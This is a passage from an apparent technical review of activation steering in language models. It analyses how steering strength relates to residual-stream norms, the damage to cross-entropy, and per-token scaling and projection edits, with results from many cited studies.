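| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

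The probability of "happy" peaks at α = 2.25 in this context. In a context that already suggests joy, with starting probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, it peaks at α = 0.90. At α = 2, the joy words have 57% of the probability in the first context and 93% in the second.

The last column of the table follows an S-shape. If F is the probability of the whole concept, then

log(F / (1 − F)) = log(F₀ / (1 − F₀)) + ν(α)

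where F₀ is the unsteered probability, and ν(α) adds up the gap between the average log-odds inside and outside the concept as α increases. A constant gap would give an exact logistic curve. In general the gap changes with α, which stretches the curve in places, but the target concept's probability always rises.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. (Perplexity is its exponential.) For small α, it increases by

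ΔCE ≈ ½ α² · Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. The concept's probability, by contrast, grows in proportion to α at first. Halving a weak coefficient therefore halves its effect but cuts the damage to a quarter. The approximation soon becomes too low, though. In the first joy context it gives 0.015 at α = 0.5 and 0.24 at α = 2, while the exact increases are 0.018 and 0.53.

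### The limit for a real transformer

In a real transformer, the residual stream after the last block is

h_final = h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything that the blocks after the steered layer have written. These blocks read normalized copies, so their outputs stay bounded however large α becomes. The term αv has no such bound and eventually dominates. After the final normalization, the scores for the next token approach

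LN(±v) Wᵀ

Here LN is LayerNorm or RMSNorm, W is the output matrix, and the sign is that of α. This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so the model would give the same next-token probabilities after every text. Cross-entropy therefore levels off at large α.

At α = 200, the most likely tokens with the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those with the maths vector included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". If a researcher also adds the vector at every generated token, the model draws each word from nearly the same short list. That would explain much of the repetition seen under strong steering, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not measure repetition.

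The α needed depends on the length of the rest of the final stream, h + R(α). If h + R(α) has length 400 and is perpendicular to v, an addition of length 1,200 brings the cosine between the final stream and v to 0.95. If h + R(α) is ten times as long, the addition must also be ten times as long to reach the same cosine.

### From α to relative strength

The other results come from a model without normalization, so they describe the effect of α and say nothing directly about α/r, the relative strength. Applying them to α/r is an inference. It can be checked exactly in one case, where a researcher steers after the last block and only the final normalization and the output matrix remain. Take a token with a concept score of zero and relative strength k = α/r, and let s be the unit steering vector. With RMSNorm, the new score of token z is

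new score = (old score + √d · k · (w_z · s)) / √(1 + k²)

where w_z is the row of W for token z, with the learned gain included. For small k, the denominator is close to 1 and k takes the place of α in the simplified model. For large k, the old scores shrink towards zero and the steering term levels off at √d · (w_z · s), which is the limit above.

A steering vector of length 20 adds 20% of the maximum steering term at a token with norm 100. At a token with norm 10, it adds 89% and shrinks the original word scores to 45% of their size. Shrinking all the scores has the same effect as sampling at a higher temperature, so at the second token sensible words also lose much of their advantage over poor ones.

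This formula doesn't hold at earlier layers, because later blocks respond to the change. If damage is still roughly quadratic in k there, uneven strength does more damage than even strength with the same average. The average of k² is the square of k's average, multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of k. A CV of 12.5% therefore adds 1.6% to the damage, and a CV of 50% adds 25%. So when steering is weak, the norm differences among generated tokens in most instruction-tuned models should do little extra damage.

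### The tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models ranging from a 9-million-parameter, one-layer GPT to Qwen3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered toward twelve concepts, such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each vector, they used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 texts that expressed the concept. The negative examples were either texts expressing the opposite or texts that the steered model generated from an empty prompt.

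The rise and fall of individual token probabilities appeared across models and concepts. The plots followed the eight tokens that were most likely at the largest coefficient. This choice favours tokens with high probability under strong steering, but most of them still peaked at a smaller coefficient and then declined. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a coefficient of zero and flat at large coefficients. For the evil vector, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell as the coefficient rose.

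The predicted S-shape held less reliably. At each coefficient, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had Gemma 3 12B judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and the most likely tokens there were often unrelated to the concept. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and the curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. The theory also predicts that tokens with extreme log-odds dominate at large α, which was generally true at the final layer but not at intermediate ones.

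Some failures were in the text itself. At certain coefficients, the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop instead of a word related to the concept, and the output degenerated. Other failures were errors by the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured probability rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed most of that first rise.

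The original judging prompt accepted any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. A curve near 100% can therefore reflect either fluent text about the concept or a string of related words, and telling them apart requires a separate measure such as cross-entropy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest α before the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the value below it that gives the strongest concept while keeping the damage within a set limit. With a constant vector, the prompts whose output degenerates first determine this maximum α for all the others.

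### The spread of concept scores from token to token

An average over many completions can hide large differences between tokens, such as the wide spread of concept scores that Aparin and Gaintseva found when they tuned a constant α to an average target. To remove the spread, they used the angle formula in reverse, which gives the coefficient that takes a token with norm r and starting score c to a target score γ:

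α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Coefficients computed this way bring every token to the same score by construction. The wide spread of scores under a constant coefficient is the informative result, because it shows how much real tokens differ in r and c, the two quantities the formula depends on.

The next table separates their effects for a target of 0.5. The constant coefficient is 28.9, the right value for a token with norm 50 and a starting score of zero. The other norms are 12.5% above and below 50, which is the typical variation in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The starting scores of ±0.1 are illustrative.

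| Norm r | Starting score c | Score after adding 28.9 | Coefficient needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 28.9 |
| 56.25 | 0 | 0.46 | 32.5 |
| 43.75 | 0 | 0.55 | 25.3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 23.7 |
| 50 | −0.1 | 0.43 | 33.7 |

A modest difference in starting score matters slightly more here than a typical difference in norm. Aparin and Gaintseva's results also suggest that the norm is only part of the cause. A method they tested rotates every token's activation by the same angle, whatever its norm, and still left a wide spread. Scaling the vector to each token's norm should therefore narrow the spread but not eliminate it.

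### From a disturbed state to a spoiled text

A spread in concept scores need not produce an equal spread in the output, because models absorb small disturbances, an effect known as activation plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus are more pronounced when measured further from the disturbance, which suggests that each additional layer absorbs some of the change.

Models appear to learn plateaus. According to *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, randomly initialized models don't have stable regions, and the regions in trained models seem to correspond to differences in meaning. Moving from one prompt's state to another's typically crosses only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of MLP gates change sign. The jump in the output therefore probably doesn't come from a single neuron switching on.

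Suppose that the plateau ends at a turn of 15° for every token. With c = 0, an addition of length 20 has almost no effect on tokens with norms above 75, and an addition of length 40 has almost none on tokens with norms above 149. As α increases, tokens with the smallest norms leave the plateau first and those with the largest norms leave last. The average over a text could then rise smoothly even if each token's response were abrupt, so a smooth S-curve is weak evidence that individual tokens respond smoothly.

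The threshold varies with the direction and the starting state, so it has to be measured. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a simple method, which moves a state in small steps toward a random activation and records the step at which the state at layer 11 has shifted by a distance of 20. A later step means a flatter plateau. Repeating this with a steering vector, on tokens of different norms, would show whether the required length grows in proportion to r.

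At the destructive end of the range, a single badly disturbed token can affect everything after it, because the model's output becomes part of its context. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of being badly wrong, 72% of 128-token answers contain at least one such token, compared with 12% if the chance is 0.1%. The quality of a steered text therefore depends more on its worst tokens than on its average token.

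Norm differences matter more for these extremes. If norms follow a bell curve with a CV of 12.5%, the smallest norm among 128 generated tokens is typically about a third below the mean. A constant vector that turns the average token's activation by 21.8° turns this one by about 31°. If the model then produces a stray full stop or repeats a word, it generates the next token from an odd context, with the same vector added again. The degenerate punctuation that Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't check whether it began at tokens with small norms.

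### How much the norm explains

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, provides the strongest evidence for other causes. It tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. Each steering vector came from 250 training pairs and was tested on 500 other questions. The thesis measured the effect as the change in the score gap between the answer that showed the behaviour and the other answer.

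Steering moved this gap in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Residual norms explain these reversals poorly, because a larger norm weakens the effect of a small addition but doesn't explain why the effect would change sign. Last-token norms also vary little in the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, though these did not include Llama 2.

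The thesis instead found two properties of the training data that predicted how well steering worked. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the differences for individual pairs and the steering vector. The other is how well the positive and negative examples separate along that vector:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

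If the two means are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher values of both properties went with larger effects and fewer reversals. The thesis concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no constant vector can represent them well.

Directional agreement is tied to the length of the steering vector, so the evidence on effect size is less clear than it seems. If all the pairs have differences of length L, their average cosine with the steering vector v is exactly ‖v‖/L. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, while in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. Each dataset was steered with the same multiples of its raw vector, so those with poor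 agreement received a much shorter addition, which would reduce the effect even if the direction were just as good. The reversals are better evidence of a problem with the direction, since a short vector would give weak effects instead of opposite ones.

The thesis also tested seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. Different kinds often produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. No kind clearly worked best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model represents the behaviour. Prompts with instructions or examples increased directional agreement within a dataset but did not make steering more reliable, so agreement may indicate that a behaviour is easy to steer without making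 it so.

Using a trained classifier's direction instead of the difference of means may not solve the problem either. Two standard classifiers separated the positive and negative examples almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. But each had only 1,000 training points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a separating direction nearly always exists, even for random labels. Finding a direction that separates the training points therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

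The thesis measured the lengths of the differences between paired examples and concluded that the spread in those lengths was "not the main culprit". It did not measure the residual norms of the tokens it steered, so it doesn't show how much of the variation among correctly steered questions comes from the norm.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by recording r, c and the unsteered probabilities at each steered token, then changing one factor at a time.

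| Possible cause | What the records should show | Change that should reduce the unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | Weaker effects at longer tokens with the same c | Scale the vector to each token's norm |
| Starting concept score | Different turns at tokens with the same norm | Compute α from both r and c |
| Length of the steering vector | Weaker effects for datasets with shorter vectors | Scale all vectors to one length |
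| Steering direction | Reversals that persist at every small coefficient | Use another direction, or one that depends on the input |
| Plateaus and boundaries | Sudden jumps, at different angles for different inputs | Find the threshold for each input |
| Unsteered probabilities | Similar changes in scores but different changes in probabilities | Compare scores instead of probabilities |

Each test should also include a random vector of the same length as a control. To study differences between models, researchers could plot the eleven models' curves against relative strength instead of α. If the curves moved much closer together, the norm would explain most of the difference in the coefficients those models need.

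## Scaling the added vector to the residual norm

A researcher who wants even steering can fix the relative strength of the addition instead of its length. There are two ways to do this, and they are easy to confuse because both express the coefficient as a fraction of the residual norm. Layer-average scaling uses the typical norm r̄ at the steered layer and adds the same vector at every token:

h ← h + α r̄ v̂

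Per-token scaling uses each token's own norm:

h ← h + α‖h‖ v̂

In both rules, v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Layer-average scaling makes coefficients comparable between layers and between models, but it still adds a vector of the same size to every token within a layer, so short residual vectors change direction more than long ones. Per-token scaling also removes this difference.

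### Relative strength as a measure of dose

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used a layer average to study how strongly one can steer a model before it loses other abilities. The study covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each layer, Raj rescaled the difference-of-means vectors for all the behaviours to their average length m and measured the mean residual norm r̄ without steering. The relative strength of a coefficient α is then

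η = |α| · m / r̄

If m is 10 and r̄ is 50, for example, α = 1 gives η = 0.2.

For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering could shift the behaviour furthest in both directions combined. For each direction at that layer, Raj then looked for the coefficient between −2 and 2 that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit. Raj tested these settings, unchanged, on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and stayed within the limit.

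| Permitted loss | Settings with a nonzero coefficient (of 56) | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from lost abilities. Raj notes that the statistical test is conservative at this limit and may exaggerate the problem. Across all distinct settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

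The three benchmarks didn't capture all the damage. With a permitted loss of 3 points, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average and accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 10.2 points, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings. In open-ended answers, sycophancy rose or fell as intended, but hallucination scores rose slightly whichever way Raj steered.

Settings with a larger η did more damage to next-token prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The linear correlation was between 0.71 and 0.94 within each model but only 0.63 across all four, which suggests that the same η does more damage in some models than in others.

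Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee equal effects at different depths either. In a separate experiment, Raj set η to 0.20 at seven depths and measured how much steering toward one behaviour changed the others. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. These figures measure side effects, so the effect on the intended behaviour may vary differently with depth.

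### Matching strengths between models

The raw coefficients that give the same relative strength can differ widely between models. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction that separates moral questions about rules from those about consequences, and added it at the last prompt token. In Qwen2.5 7B, Shi used a unit vector with α = 60 at a layer where the mean residual norm is about 430, for a relative strength of 0.14. Matching this in Llama 3.1 8B took α = 2, which implies a norm of about 14. If Shi had swapped the two coefficients, adding the vector would have rotated a residual state perpendicular to it by 77° in Llama and 0.3° in Qwen.

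Shi takes the similar results in the two models as evidence that the ratio matters, not the raw coefficient. That is plausible, but one matched pair of settings is a weak test. In Qwen, the effect grew steadily up to α = 60 and became irregular above that. If Shi is right, the effect in Llama should become irregular just above α = 2.

Shi attributes Qwen's high norm to quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Shi says the 4-bit format in this study raises the norm from about 50 to about 430 without changing the relative scale of the intervention. This explanation is doubtful because quantized weights approximate the original ones, so a nearly ninefold increase would be surprising, and because Llama ran in the same 4-bit format.

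Other researchers have also found much higher norms in Qwen than in Llama. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports means of 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. Shi acknowledges that the experiment still needs repeating at full precision. The calibration is valid either way, because it uses the quantized model's own norm.

### Raw and scaled vectors compared

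Raw coefficients can also distort comparisons between models in the same family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* steered five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, toward concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer with raw difference vectors and one fixed coefficient. But the relative strength of the raw vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across models, with no clear relation to size.

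The audit then set the vector's length to a fraction of the residual norm at the steered layer, and chose the layer and the fraction using one set of concepts before testing on others. The trend was no longer significant. Its slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, so a moderate trend is still possible.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of raw and norm-scaled vectors, but it doesn't show that scaling removed the trend. The original trend was in the probability of a target word. When the audit measured the target concept against a control concept instead, even raw vectors at a fixed layer and coefficient showed no significant trend, so changing the measure was enough to remove it.

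Scaling also did not produce one setting that worked well for every model. When the added vector was as long as the residual norm and was added two-thirds of the way through the layers, the share of concepts that passed the audit's tests ranged from 25% to 88% across the five models. With the layer and the fraction of the residual norm chosen separately for each model, the share ranged from 71% to 100% on a larger set of concepts.

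### Which norms to average

Layer-average scaling also depends on which tokens the average includes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* averages over every prompt token, including the formatting tokens at the start of a chat, which gives the norm of 1,577 for Qwen. Generated tokens had a mean norm of only about 840. A vector of length 1,000 therefore has a relative strength of 0.63 by the prompt average, enough to turn a perpendicular state by 32°, but 1.19 at a typical generated token, where it turns such a state by 50°. The paper's measurements fit the higher strength, since steering made the residual vectors 1.57 times as long and the prompt average would predict 1.18.

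*Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead averages the norms of the negative examples and multiplies that average by a weak, intermediate or strong coefficient. Even with this scaling, it defines the coefficients separately for each model and layer.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) takes the norm of the average activation rather than averaging the activations' norms. The norm of the average is never larger than the average of the norms, and it is smaller when the activations point in different directions. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 50 have an average norm of 50, but their average is a vector only about 35 long. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore gives a different steering strength under each convention.

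The most useful average covers only the tokens that the researcher plans to steer.

### Scaling at every token

Per-token scaling doesn't require an average. The table compares per-token scaling with α = 0.3 to adding a constant vector of length 15, at three tokens whose states are initially perpendicular to the steering direction.

| Residual norm | Length added at α = 0.3 | Turn | Turn with a constant vector of length 15 |
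|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 16.7° | 56.3° |
| 50 | 15 | 16.7° | 16.7° |
| 2,000 | 600 | 16.7° | 0.4° |

Per-token scaling also lengthens every residual vector by 4.4%, so later sublayers change its direction slightly less, and the reduction is the same at each token.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule during generation in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It tests values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which turn a perpendicular state by up to 45°. The same grid is used for all three models, whereas the raw coefficients in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* go up to 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama.

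Their main contribution is a better steering direction. They start with the usual difference-of-means vector and remove components that vary as much in other concepts as in the target one. The resulting vectors outperformed six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward specific topics, they scored 75% to 151% higher than plain difference-of-means vectors. Both kinds of vector had the same per-token scaling, so the improvement comes from the direction.

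Even with scaling, replies also got worse over long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3 8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10% with difference-of-means vectors and from 93% to 80% with the improved vectors.

Vitenko uses the same rule in VERS, which shortens a reasoning model's solutions by adding the vector at paragraph breaks. The experiment on Qwen3 1.7B sets α = 1, which turns a state perpendicular to the vector by 45°, and adds the vector only after the first 256 generated tokens. On 1,319 grade-school maths questions, this cut generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. On an easier subset of these questions, random vectors of the same length did not reduce the token count and left accuracy almost unchanged.

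Vitenko still had to tune α for larger Qwen3 models, choosing 0.75 for the models with 8 and 30 billion parameters and 1.5 for the one with 235 billion. Some of this variation arises because Vitenko chose α to get roughly the same saving in each model. The twofold difference is still small compared with the 30-fold difference between Shi's raw coefficients for Qwen and Llama.

### When per-token scaling should help

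Neither study shows how much per-token scaling improves on a constant vector, because all their additive methods and controls scale the vector. The geometry suggests that the benefit depends on which tokens the researcher steers. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a constant vector 40% as long as the mean norm turns most perpendicular states by 20° to 25°, so the gain from per-token scaling is probably too small to matter for most purposes.

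Gemma 2 9B is a better candidate. Aparin and Gaintseva found a coefficient of variation of 53% in its residual norm at the last prompt token. A constant vector of the same relative length turns the residual by 14.6° when the norm is one standard deviation above the mean and by 40.4° when it is one standard deviation below.

The closest experimental comparison is in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which changes selected activations, each in proportion to its current value, instead of scaling a whole vector. With this method, Gemma 2 9B averaged 84.0% accuracy on commonsense and maths questions. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a fixed vector replaced the proportional change, and by 0.9 points when every selected activation changed by the same proportion. Doubling all the activations doubles the proportional edit, just as it doubles the added vector under per-token scaling. But the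 edit's direction also changes from token to token, so the 1.9-point drop doesn't measure the benefit of scaling the length alone.

### How large the fraction should be

Expressing α as a fraction of the residual norm makes it easy to interpret, but its value still has to be chosen. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotions such as fear, argues against this scaling because α = 1 would have added too long a vector. At the steered layers, the mean residual norm was about 244 to 391, while the raw difference vectors had norms of only 33 to 59. The added vector would have been about seven times as long as the raw difference vectors, and the paper expects this to produce degenerate text.

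This is an objection to using α = 1 as the standard strength. A researcher who prefers the length of the raw vector can set α to about 0.14. That value is also Shi's ratio, and it falls within the range of 0.12 to 0.27 for the raw vectors in the Qwen3 models. These figures suggest that an ordinary difference-of-means vector is often between a tenth and a quarter as long as the residual vector.

Some models tolerate much larger additions, at least at a few tokens. In a blind review of 200 pairs of correct maths solutions, a language model accepted 83.5% of those steered with VERS as worked examples, and 85.0% of the unsteered ones. But on competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of steered solutions. With α = 2, the 235-billion-parameter model reached the token limit in 39% of its answers.

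A smaller fraction can also keep most of the benefit while losing less accuracy. On another 400 maths questions, Vitenko found that α = 1 reduced token use by 32.2% and accuracy by 3.1 points, while α = 0.5 reduced them by 29.8% and 1.6 points. The norm-scaled vectors in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* also worked best at low to intermediate fractions.

The added vector can also be scaled to the spread of activations along the steering direction. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that edits the outputs of selected attention heads, multiplies the unit vector by α and by σ, the standard deviation of the activations along it. α is therefore the size of the shift in standard deviations. With σ = 3 and α = 5, the added vector has length 15. But σ is the same for every token, so this method, like layer-average scaling, doesn't adjust for differences between tokens.

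Shi also checked whether the steered states were unusual, but measured the spread separately for each coordinate. With α = 60, 94.2% of the coordinates stayed within three standard deviations of their normal mean. This is weak evidence that the states were normal, because a vector of length 60 spread over 3,584 coordinates changes each one by only about 1. The state can move far along the steering direction while almost every coordinate stays in its usual range.

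### Tokens with the same norm can still need different amounts

Per-token scaling turns states with the same starting concept score by the same angle, but the angle varies with that score. With α = 0.3, a state with a score of zero turns by 16.7°, one with 0.5 by 12.7°, and one with −0.5 by 17.0°. Their scores become 0.29, 0.68 and −0.23, so most of the original spread remains.

Turning every token's activation equally may also be the wrong goal. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that a written instruction acts like a steering intervention with a different strength at each token. Its method therefore calculates a separate coefficient for each token and is trained to reproduce the activations an instruction would have caused.

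*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes other rules for adjusting the steering strength. Dynamic activation composition compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without strong steering, and steers weakly where the two hardly differ. Adaptive activation steering scores the activation with a probe (a small classifier) and steers more strongly where the score is low. Prefix steering applies a constant coefficient only at the first few steered positions, or only at the last prompt token.

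These rules depend on what the model is about to write or already represents, and the norm contains little of that information. A researcher could combine them with per-token scaling by using a rule to set α and the norm to convert α into a length.

### The risk at the first token

Per-token scaling has a drawback at tokens with massive activations, such as the first token of a Llama or Qwen prompt. Adding a constant vector barely changes the direction of that token's residual vector, but adding a norm-scaled one rotates it as much as any other token's.

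Suppose the first token has norm 2,000 in a model with d = 4,096, where its normalized copy has length 64. A constant vector of length 15 adds a component of length 0.5 to the normalized copy. Scaling the vector with α = 0.3 instead gives a component of length 18. The token's ordinary content may have length less than 2 in that copy, so the steering vector would be far larger than anything else in it except the massive activation.

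Norm-scaled steering at the first token could disturb the attention sink in two ways. The first token's keys might no longer match the queries of later tokens, which would then attend elsewhere. Or the sink might survive but its normally very short value vectors might become longer, so every later token would copy some of the steering vector from it. Both are inferences from the geometry and from how sinks work. The available experiments change sink tokens in other ways and don't test norm-scaled steering.

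*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) is the closest test. It studies a Llama-based speech model in which some tokens in the middle of the input act as sinks. Rotating two of these tokens toward nearby ordinary tokens removed both the sinks and their massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token toward the BOS token created both. Rotation can therefore remove a sink, but these rotations were chosen to target the directions that distinguish sinks from other tokens. A steering vector for an unrelated concept may have much less effect.

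*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) directly reduced the size of massive activations and found that attention sinks generally weakened, though irregularly. With α = 0.3, the massive activation keeps about 96% of its length in the normalized copy, so this effect alone would probably be small, but with α = 1 it keeps only 71%.

A weaker sink isn't necessarily harmful. *BOS Summary* (2026) changed the attention mask while the model read the prompt, so that the BOS token's representation depended on the input. Later tokens paid less attention to the BOS token and more to the rest of the prompt, and performance improved. But that representation contained information about the prompt, whereas a steering vector would add the same content for every prompt.

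Most methods in this section avoid the problem because they don't steer the start of the prompt. Raj begins steering where the answer starts, Xenos and colleagues steer generated tokens, and Shi steers only the last prompt token. A researcher who applies per-token scaling to a whole prompt can skip the first token or cap the length of the added vector. If the median norm is 50, a cap at 30% of the median gives the token with norm 2,000 a vector of length 15 instead of 600.

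VERS steers at paragraph breaks, so skipping the first token may not be enough to avoid massive activations. Line breaks are among the delimiters that can develop them in the middle of a text, and with α = 1 VERS would add a vector as long as the residual there. Recording the residual norms at paragraph breaks would show whether this happens in Qwen3.

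## Edits that set the component along the steering direction

Some edits base the change at each token on a measurement of how much of the steering direction is already present there. Scaling a steering vector to the residual norm doesn't take this amount into account.

The measurement is the dot product of the residual vector h with the unit steering vector s:

p = ⟨h, s⟩ = rc

This is the length of the component of h along s, with a minus sign if that component points away from the concept. As before, r is the residual norm and c is the concept score.

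### Removing, setting and bounding

Once p is known, a researcher can remove the component, set it to a target t, or keep it on one side of a limit τ:

- removal: h ← h − ps
- target: h ← h + (t − p)s
- floor: h ← h + max(0, τ − p)s
- cap: h ← h − max(0, p − τ)s

A floor changes only tokens whose component is below the limit, and a cap changes only those whose component is above it. All four edits leave the part of h perpendicular to s unchanged. The table shows the results for three tokens with components of −5, 2 and 30, with the target and limits set to 10, alongside the results of adding a constant 8.

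| p before | Add 8 | Remove | Set to 10 | Floor at 10 | Cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 38 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Adding 8 brings only the second token to the target. The first stays well below it, and the third, which already had three times the target, goes higher still. Setting the component brings all three to the target, with changes of +15, +8 and −20. But the last change removes most of the third token's component, even though the aim may have been to strengthen the concept. A floor avoids this, so it suits a researcher who wants at least a certain amount of a concept, while a cap sets a maximum. Removing the component is for stopping the model from using the direction at all.

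Addition is still the most popular steering function, according to the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025). Its advantage over setting the component is that it preserves the differences between tokens. If s represents positive sentiment, those differences may separate a mildly pleased sentence from a delighted one.

Addition also has some theoretical support. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that steers one concept's activations to another's with the least squared change. This edit only adds the difference between the two concepts' average activations. However, the result concerns averages over many texts, and individual tokens can still end up far from the target.

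### Subtracting a concept compared with removing it

To turn a past-tense sentence into the future tense, a researcher can add a "future" vector and also take away the "past". *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* tried two ways of doing this, with unit vectors s_T for the target tense and s_S for the source:

- full subtraction: h ← h + αs_T − αs_S
- projection subtraction: h ← h + αs_T − ⟨h, s_S⟩s_S

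Full subtraction removes the same amount regardless of how much of the source tense is present. Suppose α = 100, the component along "past" is 30, and the two tense directions are perpendicular. Full subtraction leaves a component of −70, which is further from zero than before, while projection subtraction leaves zero.

Compared with adding the target alone, full subtraction lowered steering performance by 4% on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by 12.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also made steering less selective, so changing the tense more often changed the aspect too, or the reverse. Projection subtraction mostly avoided both problems. The study suggests that full subtraction disturbs the residual stream too much, which fits the arithmetic above.

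But neither kind of subtraction was clearly better than adding the target alone. In a small follow-up on where to steer, the token positions that worked with full subtraction also worked without it. The study is evidence that removing a component works better than subtracting a constant, but it doesn't show that the old tense has to be removed.

### How these edits depend on the norm

Removing the component needs no calibration to the residual norm, because p is proportional to r. If c = 0.1, a residual vector with norm 50 loses a component of length 5, and one with norm 500 loses a component of length 50. Both turn by 5.7° and end up at right angles to s.

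Removal also rotates first tokens with massive activations less than norm-scaled addition does. In a model with d = 4,096, the typical coordinate of a unit vector is about 1/64, so a massive coordinate of 2,000 contributes about 31 to p. Removing a component of that length rotates the token's residual vector by 0.9°, while norm-scaled addition with α = 0.3 would rotate it by about 17°.

A fixed target does not adjust to the token's norm. If a token's component along the steering direction, p, is 0, setting it to 10 is the same as adding a steering vector of norm 10. This turns a token with norm 10 by 45° but one with norm 2,000 by only 0.3°. A target taken from an early layer is also too low for a later one, since the tense and aspect components grow with depth roughly as the norm does.

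Choosing the target t separately for each layer removes the differences between layers. This may be enough for generated text in most instruction-tuned models. If two tokens start with no component along the steering direction and have norms 12.5% above and below 50, a target of 10 gives them concept scores of 0.18 and 0.22.

To adjust for individual tokens as well, a researcher can make the target a share of the norm, t = κr. The new concept score is then

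c_new = κ / √(κ² + 1 − c²)

With κ = 0.2, tokens with starting scores of 0, 0.5 and −0.5 end up at 0.20, 0.23 and 0.23, whereas norm-scaled addition left most of their original spread. Specifying the target as an angle removes the small remaining difference. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) limits the angle by setting a minimum, separately for each layer, on the cosine between the residual vector and a "coherent English" direction.

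### When zero is the wrong reference

Removal sets p to 0, which may not be a neutral value. Residual vectors are not centred on zero because they share a good deal of content regardless of the text, so their average can have a large component along s.

Suppose s represents positive sentiment, and p averages 30 over positive reviews and 20 over negative ones. Neutral text probably averages around 25. Removing the component sets p to zero at every token, which is 20 below the negative average, or twice the gap between the negative and positive averages. The model may rarely or never have had such activations in training. The result could be extremely negative text or simply bad text.

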